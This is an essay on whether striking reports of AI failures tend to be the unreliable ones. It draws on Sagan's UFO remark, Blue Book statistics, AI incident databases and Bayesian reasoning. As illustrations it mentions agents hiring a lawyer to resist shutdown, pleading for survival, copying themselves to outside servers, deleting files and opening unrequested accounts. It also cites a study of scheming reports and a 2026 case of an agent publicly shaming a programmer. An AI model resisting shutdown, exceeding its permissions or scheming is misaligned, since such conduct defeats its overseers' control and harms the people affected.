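# Sagan's dilemma in AI incident reporting: are the striking reports the unreliable ones?

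## What Sagan said, and what AI incident databases are

AI incident databases are public collections of accounts of AI systems going wrong, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a face-matching program leading police to the wrong person. The best-known ones take most of their material from the news. Researchers and regulators use them to learn how AI fails in practice, so it matters whether the entries are true and typical.

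The astronomer Carl Sagan, who spent decades answering letters about flying saucers, remarked that the trustworthy reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs) were dull and the exciting ones were untrustworthy. If the same is true of reports of AI failures, the database entries that would teach the most about new kinds of failure are the least trustworthy. "Sagan's dilemma" is a convenient name for this problem, not an established term.

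### The remark and where it comes from

The shortest wording, and the one people quote, is "The reliable cases are uninteresting and the interesting cases are unreliable." It is also the worst sourced. Notable Quotes, a quotation website, credits it to Sagan's *Other Worlds* without giving a page number. The book exists (the Author Wars' entry for it describes a 159-page Bantam paperback from 1975), but a quotation site is weak evidence for the exact words.

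The gist has better support. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a long survey of thinking about extraterrestrial life, reports that Sagan maintained that no case is both reliable and exotic. The idea may be older than the paperback, because Freitas cites it under the same reference number as points he credits jointly to Sagan and Thornton Page, who edited *UFOs: A Scientific Debate* in 1972.

The firmest source for Sagan's own words is *The Demon-Haunted World*, his popular book on scepticism, which came out some twenty years after the paperback. In it he wrote, "There are reliably reported cases that are unexotic, and exotic cases that are unreliable." He was answering the question of whether any credible but bizarre cases remain once the misread natural events, hoaxes and tricks of the mind are removed. Sagan thought that nobody had found any. He added that, among well over a million reports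 since 1947, he knew of none in which something that could only be a spacecraft came with evidence good enough to rule out mistake, hoax and hallucination.

Sagan had been expressing similar ideas since at least 29 July 1968, when he spoke at a symposium on UFOs held by a committee of the US House of Representatives. The official record on govinfo lists him as the third of six speakers. The transcript, which has gaps, does not include the remark, but it does include much of the thinking behind it. Sagan told the committee that neither the evidence for an extraterrestrial origin nor the evidence against one convinced him. He wanted very firm evidence before he would call alien visits likely. He also warned of strong feelings on both sides, because some people hoped for rescue from above and others could not bear the idea that humanity might be "a two-bit civilization".

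Sagan thought UFO research had a high risk of finding nothing extraterrestrial but would bring a huge gain if it did, while planetary probes and radio searches offered a moderate risk and a good return at a similar cost. He would have put most of the money into the probes and radio searches and kept moderate support for UFO work, which suggests he didn't consider the question closed.

### Three claims in one sentence

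Applying Sagan's remark beyond UFOs requires defining two terms. *Reliability* means how well the available evidence supports a report's claims. Freitas repeats a checklist for it from the writer L. Sprague de Camp, who asked for a first-hand account from a named, trained and unbiased observer, with data that others can check. The checkable data matter most, because even a witness who meets the other criteria can be wrong. *Strikingness* means how surprising the reported event is, given what people expected at the time. It replaces Sagan's "interesting" and "exotic". Freitas describes an exotic case as one that common phenomena cannot explain, unlike a moving light that might be a police helicopter.

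In Freitas's paraphrase the remark sounds like two findings, but it is only one. If no reliable case is exotic, it follows at once that no exotic case is reliable. The same goes for the 1975 wording if one takes it literally. Taken loosely, the way people take "Swedes are tall", it describes a tendency with exceptions. And it is easy to slide from either version to a conclusion about the world. That makes three claims:

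1. Among the reports in a collection, the more striking ones tend to be the less reliable ones. This negative association is the *trade-off*.
2. No report in the collection is both reliable and striking.
3. Therefore there is nothing striking out there to find.

A hypothetical database holds ten reports of AI failures. Five describe ordinary failures, such as a shop's chatbot misquoting the refund policy. The other five describe striking ones, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) opening a bank account nobody had asked for. Some reports have strong evidence, meaning logs or court records, and the rest have little more than somebody's word.

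| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event | 4 | 1 |
| Striking event | 1 | 4 |

Four of the five ordinary reports have strong evidence, compared with one of the five striking ones. The phi coefficient, the usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no traits, runs from −1 to 1. Here it is (1 × 1 − 4 × 4) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5), or −0.6, so claim 1 is true. Claim 2 is false because one report is both reliable and striking. Perhaps the company published full logs that confirm it. Suppose also that one of the four weakly supported striking reports is accurate, but the user didn't take a screenshot. Then two striking events really took place, so claim 3 is also false.

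If the company's lawyers keep those logs private, the first of the two striking reports never reaches the database. None of the nine remaining reports describes a striking event with strong evidence, and the correlation strengthens to −0.8. Claims 1 and 2 now both hold, and anyone who saw only the table would think it confirmed Sagan's sentence exactly, even though both striking events still happened.

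The step to claim 3 therefore needs an extra premise about how much evidence a real event would have left behind. Sagan supplied one for alien abductions. He pointed out that many American homes have burglar alarms with motion-triggered cameras, so if aliens had taken millions of Americans, it would be odd that none of them lived in such a home. That argument is fair, because if the abductions were real, somebody ought to have a videotape. It is weaker for AI agents, whose logs may record every step but usually sit on a company's servers, where the public rarely sees them.

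Sagan asserted claim 2, at least for cases that only a spacecraft could explain, but he did not assert claim 3. "No signal has been detected" describes the search so far, and elsewhere in the same book he recommends rejecting such claims tentatively while staying open to new data. Claim 3 also needs care when applied to AI, because the existence of alien visitors was in dispute, whereas everyone agrees that AI systems exist and fail. An AI version of claim 3 would have to be that a specific kind of event, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server without instructions, never happens outside a laboratory.

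Claims 1 and 2 also depend on two choices that the collector makes. The first is where to set the bar for "reliable". If reliability is graded rather than yes or no, a high enough bar can leave almost any database with no reports that are both striking and reliable. The second is the *inclusion rule*, the rule, deliberate or not, that determines which reports enter a collection. *The UFO Enigma* (Smith, 1976), a report for the US Congress, shows how much this rule can change a collection. Sagan defined a UFO as any moving thing in the sky whose nature was not immediately understood, including cases that investigators later solved. J. Allen Hynek, the Air Force's astronomical consultant, kept the word for cases that competent people had examined and could not explain. For 1947 to 1967, Sagan's definition gives 12,097 cases and Hynek's gives 697. A trade-off across the larger set might shrink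 or disappear in the smaller one, because Hynek's rule excludes the solved cases, which probably include most of the dull and reliable reports.

### Surprise, harm and news value

Sagan could use "interesting" in several senses at once, because a spacecraft from another star would be both astonishing and front-page news everywhere. An AI incident can be interesting in one sense but not another.

If a car running on driver-assistance software fails to brake for a lorry stopped across the road and the driver dies, the *severity*, or amount of harm done, is high. The strikingness is low, because crashes of roughly this kind have been on record for about a decade and engineers know a good deal about why they happen. By contrast, an office agent told to order printer paper might order it correctly, then send the supplier a four-page letter of condolence. The letter does no harm, but nobody would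 have predicted it. There is little reason to include it in a database that selects events by the harm they do, but someone trying to find out what such agents are liable to do might learn more from it than from the crash.

*Newsworthiness*, the likelihood that news media will cover an event, is distinct from both harm and surprise. Both increase it, but so do a good picture, a famous company, and someone happening to tell a reporter. The crash might get two paragraphs in a local paper while a screenshot of the letter spreads worldwide. If the dead driver were a film star, the crash would get more coverage than the letter.

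In 1991 two Englishmen, Doug Bower and Dave Chorley, announced that they had been making crop circles for fifteen years, more recently with planks and ropes, and showed reporters how. The evidence was good, and the story was surely surprising, since some enthusiasts had declared the patterns beyond human intelligence. Yet Sagan complained in NOVA's *Interview With Carl Sagan* (1996) that the confession got very little media coverage, after the claims of alien influence had been covered prominently. In *The Demon-Haunted World* he put this down partly to sales, because crashed alien ships sell more papers than confidence tricksters do, and are more fun to believe in. If he was right, a striking correction can get less coverage than a striking claim, even when the correction is better supported.

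How striking an incident seems also changes over time. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT, and newspapers in many countries ran the story. By 2026 the same mistake is routine, though it is about as severe, since a client can still lose a case over it. A rater working today will tend to score older entries too low, so an entry's strikingness has to be judged against what people expected when the event took place.

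### The three databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in 2020. The idea comes from aviation, where shared accident records help designers avoid repeating one another's mistakes. In the database, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. A *report* is a source that describes the incident, usually a news article, and one incident may have dozens of reports. The database's incident numbers passed 1,000 in 2025.

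The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in late 2023 to give policymakers evidence on where AI does harm. The OECD defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Software finds the entries by sorting through the world's news, so the monitor is far larger than a collection that people compile by hand. It holds many thousands of entries and was adding several hundred a month in 2025.

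The AIAAIC Repository comes from an independent initiative that Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started in 2019. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Including controversies widens the scope considerably, because a system that works exactly as intended can still cause one. The repository is meant to make the people who build and deploy such systems more open and accountable. It has well over a thousand entries.

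These totals count different things, so they cannot be added together. A single well-publicised crash may appear in all three collections, as an incident with forty reports in one and a single row in another. The monitor is larger mostly because it is automated and collects more broadly, so its size does not show that it found thousands of failures the others missed. All three sort their entries by features such as the type of harm or the technology involved, but none has a standard rating for how surprising an event was when it happened. Anyone who wants to use them to test Sagan's remark has to add that rating first.

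## Whether the trade-off holds for UFO reports

Sagan's remark was a judgement from long experience, not a statistic. Testing it requires rating every report separately for reliability and strikingness, because a single score for how good a case is would mix the two.

Hynek, the Air Force's consultant, devised two measures for UFO reports, which he called strangeness and probability in *Twenty Years of UFO Reports* (1969), a talk to fellow scientists. Strangeness depends on how many details in a report need explaining and how hard they are to explain, supposing the event took place. Probability is the chance that the event happened more or less as described. Hynek estimated it from the witnesses' eyesight, medical history, training and reputation, and from how well they judged angles and speeds when tested. A case with a single witness could get no more than a quarter of the full probability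 score.

Each report then becomes a point on a diagram, with those that are both strange and probable in the top right-hand corner. If no report is both striking and reliable, that corner is empty. It could also be empty even if strange things do happen, because Hynek's rule excludes any report with only one witness from that corner, even if the event was real and astonishing.

Hynek said some reports were both strange and reliable. He had investigated cases in which solid witnesses described stalled car engines, marks on the ground or motions that seemed to defy inertia. But his probability rating mostly reflects the credibility of the witnesses, not evidence that someone else could check. He also plotted only unsolved cases, in keeping with his narrow definition of a UFO. So his diagram can show whether any reports are both strange and reliable, but not whether reliability falls as strangeness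 rises across all reports.

### The Air Force's table

That requires including the ordinary cases, as the Air Technical Intelligence Center's *Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955) does. The report is a statistical study of sightings from June 1947 to December 1952, done largely by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio.

The analysts rated each report excellent, good, doubtful or poor, based on the observer's experience and way of describing things, and on whether the account was consistent and complete. Separately, they tried to identify the object. "Unknown" meant that the description, including any manoeuvres, fitted nothing familiar. Every unknown needed a group decision, and if disagreement persisted after consultants had looked at a case, the analysts recorded it as unknown too. "Insufficient information" meant that an essential item was missing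 or too doubtful to allow an identification.

After merging reports of the same object, they had 2,199 cases. The last column below adds the two unidentified groups together.

| Rating | Cases | Unknown | Insufficient information | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 213 | 71 (33.3%) | 9 (4.2%) | 80 (37.6%) |
| Good | 757 | 188 (24.8%) | 27 (3.6%) | 215 (28.4%) |
| Doubtful | 794 | 103 (13.0%) | 111 (14.0%) | 214 (27.0%) |
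| Poor | 435 | 72 (16.6%) | 93 (21.4%) | 165 (37.9%) |

Unknowns were more common among the cases rated more reliable, the opposite of what we would expect if, as Sagan claimed, the striking reports were the unreliable ones. Of the cases rated good or excellent, 26.7% stayed unknown, against 14.2% of those in the bottom two rows. The correlation is weak (phi is about +0.16), but with this many cases it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting every witness's report separately changes little. NOUFORS's *Project Blue Book*, a UFO enthusiasts' page, gives unknown shares of 35.1%, 26.4%, 15.6% and 18.3% for all 3,201 reports, from excellent down to poor.

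However, the analysts counted reports in the "insufficient information" category as known, even though nobody could tell what they described. Poor reports were put there five times as often as excellent ones, which is part of the reason so few poor reports stayed unknown. Excluding these cases shrinks the coefficient to about +0.13. Counting them as unknown brings it to roughly zero, with about 38% of both excellent and poor reports unknown.

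The analysts would have objected to that last step, because they used the category only where nothing in the report ruled out an ordinary object. The objection is fair, but a vague report seldom contains anything that could rule one out. A report that says only that a saucer went over, for example, describes no strange movement, such as a right-angle turn, that would need explaining. The analysts also threw out about 800 reports as too nebulous or contradictory to use, and it is unknown how strange those were. The table is good evidence against a strong trade-off in these files, but much weaker evidence for the reverse.

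### Unexplained is not the same as exotic

All of this uses "unknown" as a proxy for "striking", but it is a poor one. Smith describes a scheme by the planetary scientist William Hartmann that distinguishes three kinds of flying object: unidentified, extraordinary (beyond recognised natural phenomena) and alien. Failing to identify an object is only enough to put it in the first category.

The Air Technical Intelligence Center study itself gives reasons to take that seriously. All but about 40 of the 434 unknowns were classed as unknown solely because of the manoeuvres that witnesses reported. Most of those witnesses were judging by eye, and people are bad at judging the size, distance and speed of things in the sky. A panel re-examined 164 unknowns from daylight or twilight, using extra information such as the sun's position, and found possible ordinary explanations for 57. Some of the cases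 that the analysts did identify had also looked just as bizarre beforehand as the best of the unknowns.

Only twelve unknowns came with enough detail to draw the object. In one, a radio station musician driving to work in August 1952 reported stopping about 100 yards from an object shaped like two oval meat platters put together. He said it was 75 feet long and had small propellers spinning around its edge, and that he could see a man's head and shoulders through a window. Investigators considered him a reliable observer. They found some signs of blown vegetation, but nothing unusual in the grass and soil samples. His report would score very high for strangeness on Hynek's diagram, but the one-witness rule would limit its probability score. The twelve objects differed too much to suggest a single kind of craft.

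The same study's test does not support NOUFORS's bolder claim that there was less than a 1% chance that the unknowns were "just missed knowns". The test compared knowns and unknowns on six characteristics, such as colour, shape and speed, and on five of them the groups differed by an amount that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A different mix of ordinary objects among the unknowns would also produce such differences. Stars and meteors, for instance, are easy to recognise, so few of them remain among the unknowns. When the analysts removed the astronomical cases from the knowns, only two of the six differences still met the 1% threshold.

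The share of unknowns also fell as investigation improved, from 9% of the 854 reports in 1953 and 1954 to 3% of the 131 reports in the first months of 1955, after the Air Force began sending trained staff to the scene quickly. This drop would be expected if most unknowns were ordinary objects that investigators had too little data to identify.

But investigators can also lower the figure by labelling sightings as identified on weak grounds. Hynek described a 1957 case at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, where two control tower operators with 23 years' experience between them watched an object for about six minutes, partly through binoculars, while radar tracked it for some of that time. The Air Force filed it as an aircraft, partly because, it said, the object did not meet the criteria for anything else. Such reasoning turns a striking report from good witnesses into a "known", so it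 would hide the cases that count against Sagan.

### Credible people, strange stories

James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, thought such cases were numerous. His *Statement on Unidentified Flying Objects* (1968), written for the congressional symposium where Sagan also spoke, drew on interviews with several hundred witnesses. Many of them wanted to avoid publicity. The reports that most impressed McDonald described what looked like machines at close range. He weighed eight hypotheses, including hoaxes, hallucinations, misread natural events and secret aircraft, and judged extraterrestrial devices the most likely, though he granted that the evidence was not irrefutable proof.

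Before 1966 he had interviewed 150 to 200 people whose sightings he heard about more or less by chance, and they left him only moderately puzzled. He then interviewed another 200 to 250, nearly all from cases that private UFO groups or the Air Force had already investigated, and changed his mind. The groups had screened out sightings of Venus and fireballs. This saved time in finding puzzling cases, but it also removed the cases that would show how often sober, credible people get things badly wrong.

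McDonald was right that a witness who dreads ridicule has little reason to invent a story, but such a witness can still be mistaken. Fear of ridicule could also distort the record in Sagan's favour. When Hynek asked audiences whether they had had a puzzling sighting or heard of one from a close friend, more than a tenth would raise a hand, but almost nobody had reported it officially. If careful people are the most likely to keep quiet, the files lack some of the striking and reliable reports that would fill Sagan's top right-hand corner.

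The folklorist Thomas Bullard tried to avoid the problem by choosing better witnesses. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, he gathered nearly 700 unexplained sightings by pilots, military personnel, air traffic staff, scientists and lookouts. A quarter of the reports described an object that flew fast, stopped, hovered and shot off again. Bullard thinks this consistency suggests a single anomalous phenomenon, but it might equally come from common illusions or a shared picture of what a UFO does. He had also selected cases that others had already labelled unexplained.

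He acknowledges that witnesses can be badly wrong. On 3 March 1968 the Soviet moon probe Zond IV broke up in the atmosphere over the United States, and 78 people reported it to the Air Force. Most accurately described a silent cluster of sparks, but a few described a craft, including one who reported a fat cigar of riveted metal with square lit windows and a trail of fire. That description closely resembles another of the twelve detailed unknowns, a July 1948 case in which the crew of a DC-3 airliner reported a wingless object with two rows of lighted windows and flames behind it. The likeness shows that burning debris can produce such a description, though it doesn't prove that the crew saw a meteor.

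The Phoenix Lights of 13 March 1997 are a larger example. Bullard concludes that the first of that evening's two displays was five military jets flying in formation at about 6,100 metres. He collected 128 published accounts, and 37% of them described a solid structure carrying the lights. The governor of Arizona was among those who reported seeing a huge, silent craft.

In both cases the more striking accounts were wrong. This fits the trade-off but is little evidence for it, because when the true cause is ordinary, every exotic detail is an error by definition. These cases therefore cannot show how well people would describe something that really was exotic. They do show that a witness's standing is a poor substitute for data.

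Bullard also concedes that, for now, the most reliable witnesses and most substantive cases are at "the low end of the strangeness spectrum". He puts stories of alien abduction at the high end, many of them recovered under hypnosis, which can create false memories. This may be compatible with the Air Force's table. The sightings from 1947 to 1952 mostly ranged from balloons to odd manoeuvres, and within that range the better reports were, if anything, more puzzling. Reliability probably drops sharply when the range is extended to beings that walk through walls.

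### What the recent reviews add

Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Tony Reichhardt (2025), in *Toward a Reliability Scale for Assessing Reports of Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP)*, rank sightings of UAP, the current official term for UFOs, from 0 to X by duration, independent observers, recordings, physical evidence and expert review. They give no marks for credentials, on the grounds that trained pilots make errors too. Their scale is closer to reliability as defined here than Hynek's rating of witnesses is, but it can't test the trade-off, because a sighting drops to zero once someone explains it, however good the evidence was.

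NASA's independent study panel, which reported in 2023, focused on data quality and did not try to settle individual cases. It blamed poor data on badly calibrated sensors, too few simultaneous measurements and missing information about how instruments had made their recordings. Opening remarks at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2024) hearing similarly listed a lack of timely sensor data among the problems facing the Pentagon's UFO office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that AARO repeated the point in its latest annual review, released in July 2026.

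That review, AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, covers 319 reports received between June 2024 and May 2025. The office resolved 114, all as ordinary things such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and, in one case, a man with a jet pack. It archived 191 for lack of data and selected nine for further analysis. New modelling software also let it identify 238 reports, many left over from earlier periods, as sunlight glinting off satellites. Even elite witnesses can misjudge what they see, as civilian pilots tended to place objects at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, and many of those turned out to be satellites, which orbit far higher.

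Several reports described objects near sensitive sites that seemed to outperform any known technology, but none included technical data. This is the closest a recent official document comes to Sagan's remark. However, the office archived 60% of all the year's reports because they lacked data, so the extraordinary ones may not have been much worse documented than the rest. The office does not publish a table of evidence quality against strangeness, which would settle the question.

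The Pentagon also classifies cases differently than Battelle's analysts did in the 1950s. Battelle classed about 20% of cases as unknown and 11% as having insufficient information. In August 2025, the Pentagon's figures were 2% and 57%, according to Schulze-Makuch and Reichhardt. Many sightings that Battelle would have called unknown would probably be archived today for lack of information, so the drop in the unknown share doesn't necessarily mean that sightings have become easier to explain.

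One report from the latest batch could still prove both well documented and surprising. A US Navy unit off Virginia described about 100 airborne objects and two vessels, probably uncrewed, and AARO is still investigating. If they turn out to be drones, the report will be reliable and alarming, but not exotic in Sagan's sense.

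## Why a surprising claim needs stronger evidence

Sagan's trade-off can arise just because some events are less likely than others to begin with, even if nobody selects among the reports and all of them have equally good evidence.

The reasoning rests on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The *prior odds* compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the number of times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, which take the evidence into account:

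posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Equally good evidence can leave one report probably true and a more surprising one almost certainly false. Suppose a user posts a screenshot of an AI agent misbehaving, and such a screenshot is 50 times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it did not. If it shows the agent deleting files it was supposed to keep, which is not very surprising, the prior odds might be 1 to 10. The posterior odds are then 50 to 10, a probability of about 83%. If it shows the agent hiring a lawyer to contest its own shutdown, and the prior odds of that are 1 to 10,000, the posterior odds are 50 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.5%.

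So if reliability means how probable the evidence makes a claim, more striking claims are less reliable. A rater who scored only the strength of the evidence would give both screenshots the same mark and find no trade-off. The Air Force's analysts in the 1950s came closer to scoring this way, which may be one reason their table shows so little sign of Sagan's pattern. The *confirmed share*, the fraction of reports that prove true when checked, would show the trade-off clearly. About 833 of every 1,000 reports like the first would prove true, compared with 5 of every 1,000 like the second.

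### Extraordinary claims

Sagan had a more famous sentence about this, "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which he used in his NOVA interview. He may not have been the first to say it, as the sociologist Marcello Truzzi claimed to have coined the phrase. According to *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, Truzzi's version, "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", appeared in 1978. A contributor to the American Dialect Society mailing list thread *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence* traced the exact words of Sagan's version to a quotation from him in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977.

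Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people use the slogan to dismiss research into anomalies. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. The evidence for the lawyer story would need a likelihood ratio of 50,000 to make the story as credible as the deleted files.

Ordinary records can provide evidence that strong. Suppose the law firm's invoice and the server log each have a likelihood ratio of 50, like the screenshot. If the three are independent, their ratios multiply to 125,000 and the lawyer story becomes about 93% probable. Three accounts reposting the same screenshot add nothing to it, because the reposts would appear whether or not the event took place.

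This also answers an objection in IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong*, which uses the example that every breath you take contains about one molecule from Julius Caesar's last. The claim is startling, but it follows from textbook facts about gases, without a new experiment. Those facts, however, rest on a vast amount of ordinary evidence, which is extraordinarily strong when taken together.

Sagan's warning about strong feelings is a separate reason for caution. It concerns the person judging the evidence, so it applies even to an exciting claim that was likely to begin with. With AI, some people would love to see a machine rebel, and others would lose money if one did.

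### Hume on testimony

David Hume made this argument long before Sagan. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he argued that the more unusual a reported fact is, the weaker testimony is as evidence for it. We trust witnesses because experience has taught us that they are usually right. But when a witness reports something that, in our experience, hardly ever happens, we have to weigh the usual reliability of witnesses against the rarity of the event.

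Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. When someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person was lying or had been fooled.

The maxim works well where there are only two possible answers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) imagined an urn with 999 black balls and one white one. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says it is white. The chance that it is white is 9 in 1,008, or just under 1%. With a million balls in the urn, one of them white, the chance would be about 9 in a million.

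The same problem arises with medical tests. In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024) describes a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time. Only about one positive result in 1,002 is correct, because testing a million healthy people produces about 1,000 false positives for each real case. Most people overlook this, and Millican credits Hume with spotting the mistake long before it became known as the base rate fallacy.

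### The lottery

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought Hume was wrong about miracles. He also had a large part in making Bayes' theorem known. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of Bayes' essay, including all the numerical examples, partly to refute Hume.

In a passage that Millican quotes, Price argued that if an honest witness's senses are wrong one time in ten, the witness's word gives any event a nine-in-ten probability, however improbable it was beforehand. He pointed out that newspapers consist largely of uncommon events, and that we believe them anyway. Lottery results are the extreme case, because a line in the paper is enough to convince us of a particular result despite the enormous odds against it.

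Laplace did the arithmetic for a lottery with 1,000 tickets. A witness who is right 90% of the time announces that number 79 has won. There are two ways this could come about:

- Number 79 won and the witness reported it correctly. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000.
- Another number won, the witness gave a false report, and out of the 999 wrong numbers happened to choose 79. The probability is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000.

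The report is nine times as likely to be true as false, so it is 90% credible. The prior odds of 1 to 999 did not lower its credibility.

Bayes' theorem still holds here, but the likelihood ratio has changed. If 79 won, the witness says "79" nine times in ten. If it did not, the witness says "79" about once in 10,000 times, because the errors are spread evenly over the wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991, which turns odds of 999 to 1 against 79 into odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. A witness who names one ticket in a thousand gives far stronger evidence than one who says "white" or "black", even if both are right equally often.

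If half of all false reports name number 79, perhaps because the witness has bet on it, the probability of a false report of 79 rises to 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or about 500 in 10,000. The probability of a true report of 79 is still 9 in 10,000, so the credibility of the report drops from 90% to about 2%. In Laplace's own example, a witness with a stake in number 79 names it in one false report in nine, which lowers the credibility to 7.5%.

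Number 79 was just as improbable before the bet as after it, so improbability alone does not discredit a report. The damage comes from false reports gathering on the same content. For reports from a single source, the rule is:

odds that the report is true = the source's usual odds of being right × (share of its true reports with this content ÷ share of its false reports with this content)

For the honest lottery witness, one in a thousand true reports names number 79, and so does one in a thousand false reports. The fraction is therefore 1, and the usual odds of 9 to 1 don't change. With the bet, the fraction falls to 1/500. It is even lower for the urn, because only one in a thousand true reports is of a white ball, while nearly all false reports are.

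Price remarked that we would readily believe that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate if told it was number 1, although both are equally likely. Number 1 makes a better story, so someone might be tempted to invent it.

Reports of rare events can be more likely to be false even when nobody is tempted to misreport them. Millican describes a newspaper that prints the result of a daily draw with four possible outcomes, each a hundred times rarer than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong outcomes.

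| Outcome | How often it happens | Chance that a report of it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% of draws | 99.99% |
| B | about 1 in 100 | 49.24% |
| C | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.95% |
| D | about 1 in a million | under 0.01% |

This is a perfect trade-off between surprise and reliability, and it arises even though the clerk is merely careless and doesn't favor striking outcomes. Outcome D almost never happens, but the clerk reports it by mistake as often as C, so it accounts for a third of the false reports. The lottery doesn't have this problem because all its tickets are equally unlikely to win.

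Millican thinks Hume overlooked how many different ways a report can be false. Hume's maxim compares the chance of the event with the chance that the witness is wrong about anything at all, whereas Millican's corrected version compares it with the chance of a false report of that particular event. This rule is better but harder to use, because it requires knowing something about what people get wrong and what they make up.

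### What people make up about AI

In the second part of "Of Miracles", Hume observed that people find surprise and wonder pleasant and enjoy passing them on. He gave an everyday example from country towns, where two young people of equal rank need only meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are engaged. Such rumours are not improbable, but sensible people discount them because they are fun to spread.

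The AI equivalent is the viral screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts showing AI systems secretly pursuing aims their users had not given them, or doing something close to it. They list four ways such a post can mislead: the screenshot may be forged, the user may exaggerate, an ordinary bug may look like scheming, or the behaviour may come from a laboratory experiment rather than ordinary use. To keep out forgeries, they told the AI model that scored the posts to filter out promotion, scams, memes and jokes.

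Forged screenshots, marketing, jokes and experiments are all likely to produce more misleading reports of striking behaviour than of dull behaviour. Somebody who forges a screenshot to get attention has no reason to forge a dull one. A firm that sells software for supervising agents benefits more from a story about a rogue agent than from one about a slow agent. Jokes depend on a premise the audience already knows, and the computer that resists being switched off has been familiar to filmgoers since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Researchers often design experiments to draw out alarming behaviour. The need for a filter suggests that misleading posts are common, but measuring how common they are for each kind of behaviour would require checking a sample of posts of every kind.

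If false reports do cluster like this, the trade-off should be strong for some surprises and weak for others. Suppose that 60% of the posts from some source are true, so the usual odds are 3 to 2. Suppose also that posts about an AI agent pleading for its survival make up 1 in 500 of the true posts and 1 in 5 of the false ones. By the rule above, such a post has a 1.5% chance of being true. Now take a post about an agent that converted every oven temperature to kelvin while translating a cookbook. Posts like that make up only 1 in 100,000 of the true ones, but hardly anyone would bother to invent one, so they also make up 1 in 100,000 of the false ones. This post still has a 60% chance of being true, even though posts like it are 200 times rarer than pleas for survival among the true posts.

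By this reasoning, striking reports deserve the most suspicion when they fit a familiar story. A strange failure that fits no story can be both surprising and believable, but few people would bother to report it.

The strength of agreement between witnesses also depends on how likely they are to make the same false report. Laplace considered two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn holding a hundred numbers. If they have not conspired, the odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1, because two false reports would seldom name the same number by chance. With only two numbers in the urn, the odds are 21 to 1. But if each witness names number 2 in half of their false reports, the odds with a hundred numbers fall to slightly worse than even.

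Sagan discounted the similarity of alien abduction stories because films, books and television had taught everyone how such a story goes. By the same logic, a hundred posts about chatbots begging for their lives may be weaker evidence than two independent complaints about a chatbot using kelvin, which is not a familiar story.

Better evidence helps by making false reports harder to produce. Shaffer Shane and colleagues distinguish screenshots, which anyone can doctor, from chatbot services' public links to conversations, which they say users cannot fake. A link should therefore have a much higher likelihood ratio than a screenshot of the same exchange. But it proves only that the exchange took place, and the user may still have misunderstood it.

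Readers also risk counting surprise twice. The same researchers told their scoring model to consider how plausible the evidence was and to assume a mundane error when in doubt, which is a sensible use of prior odds. But a reader who sees a dramatic report with a middling score and marks it down further for being dramatic is applying those odds a second time.

### When the surprising thing has already happened

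How surprising a claim seems depends on when and where someone judges it, as Hume's best-known example shows. An Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first accounts of water freezing. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", even though his conclusion was wrong and a winter journey north would have corrected it. Millican notes the awkward implication that people who followed Hume strictly might never accept testimony about a new phenomenon.

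Anyone judging reports about AI is in a position like the prince's, because most of their experience comes from older systems. How much one confirmed case should change their estimate depends on why the prior odds were low. A lottery ticket has low odds because it is one of a large, known number of tickets, so a confirmed win for number 79 doesn't improve its chances next week. A new kind of AI failure may have low prior odds because nobody knows whether it can happen at all, and then a single confirmed example makes further cases much more likely than they had seemed.

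A reader might be 99% sure that AI agents never hire lawyers, and guess that if they ever do, one such claim in a hundred is genuine. The prior probability of any one claim is then 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, and a screenshot with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises it to about 0.5%. Once someone confirms a case, the reader knows that agents sometimes hire lawyers, so the prior probability of the next claim is 1 in 100. A screenshot with the same likelihood ratio now makes that claim about 34% probable.

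The next report is also less striking, since people have already heard of such a thing. In early 2026, for example, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a programmer who had rejected its code, and the programmer documented the episode publicly. A second report of that kind would be less surprising and more likely to be true, even before anyone checked its evidence. Reports of a kind of event can thus become less striking and more reliable without any change in how people gather evidence.

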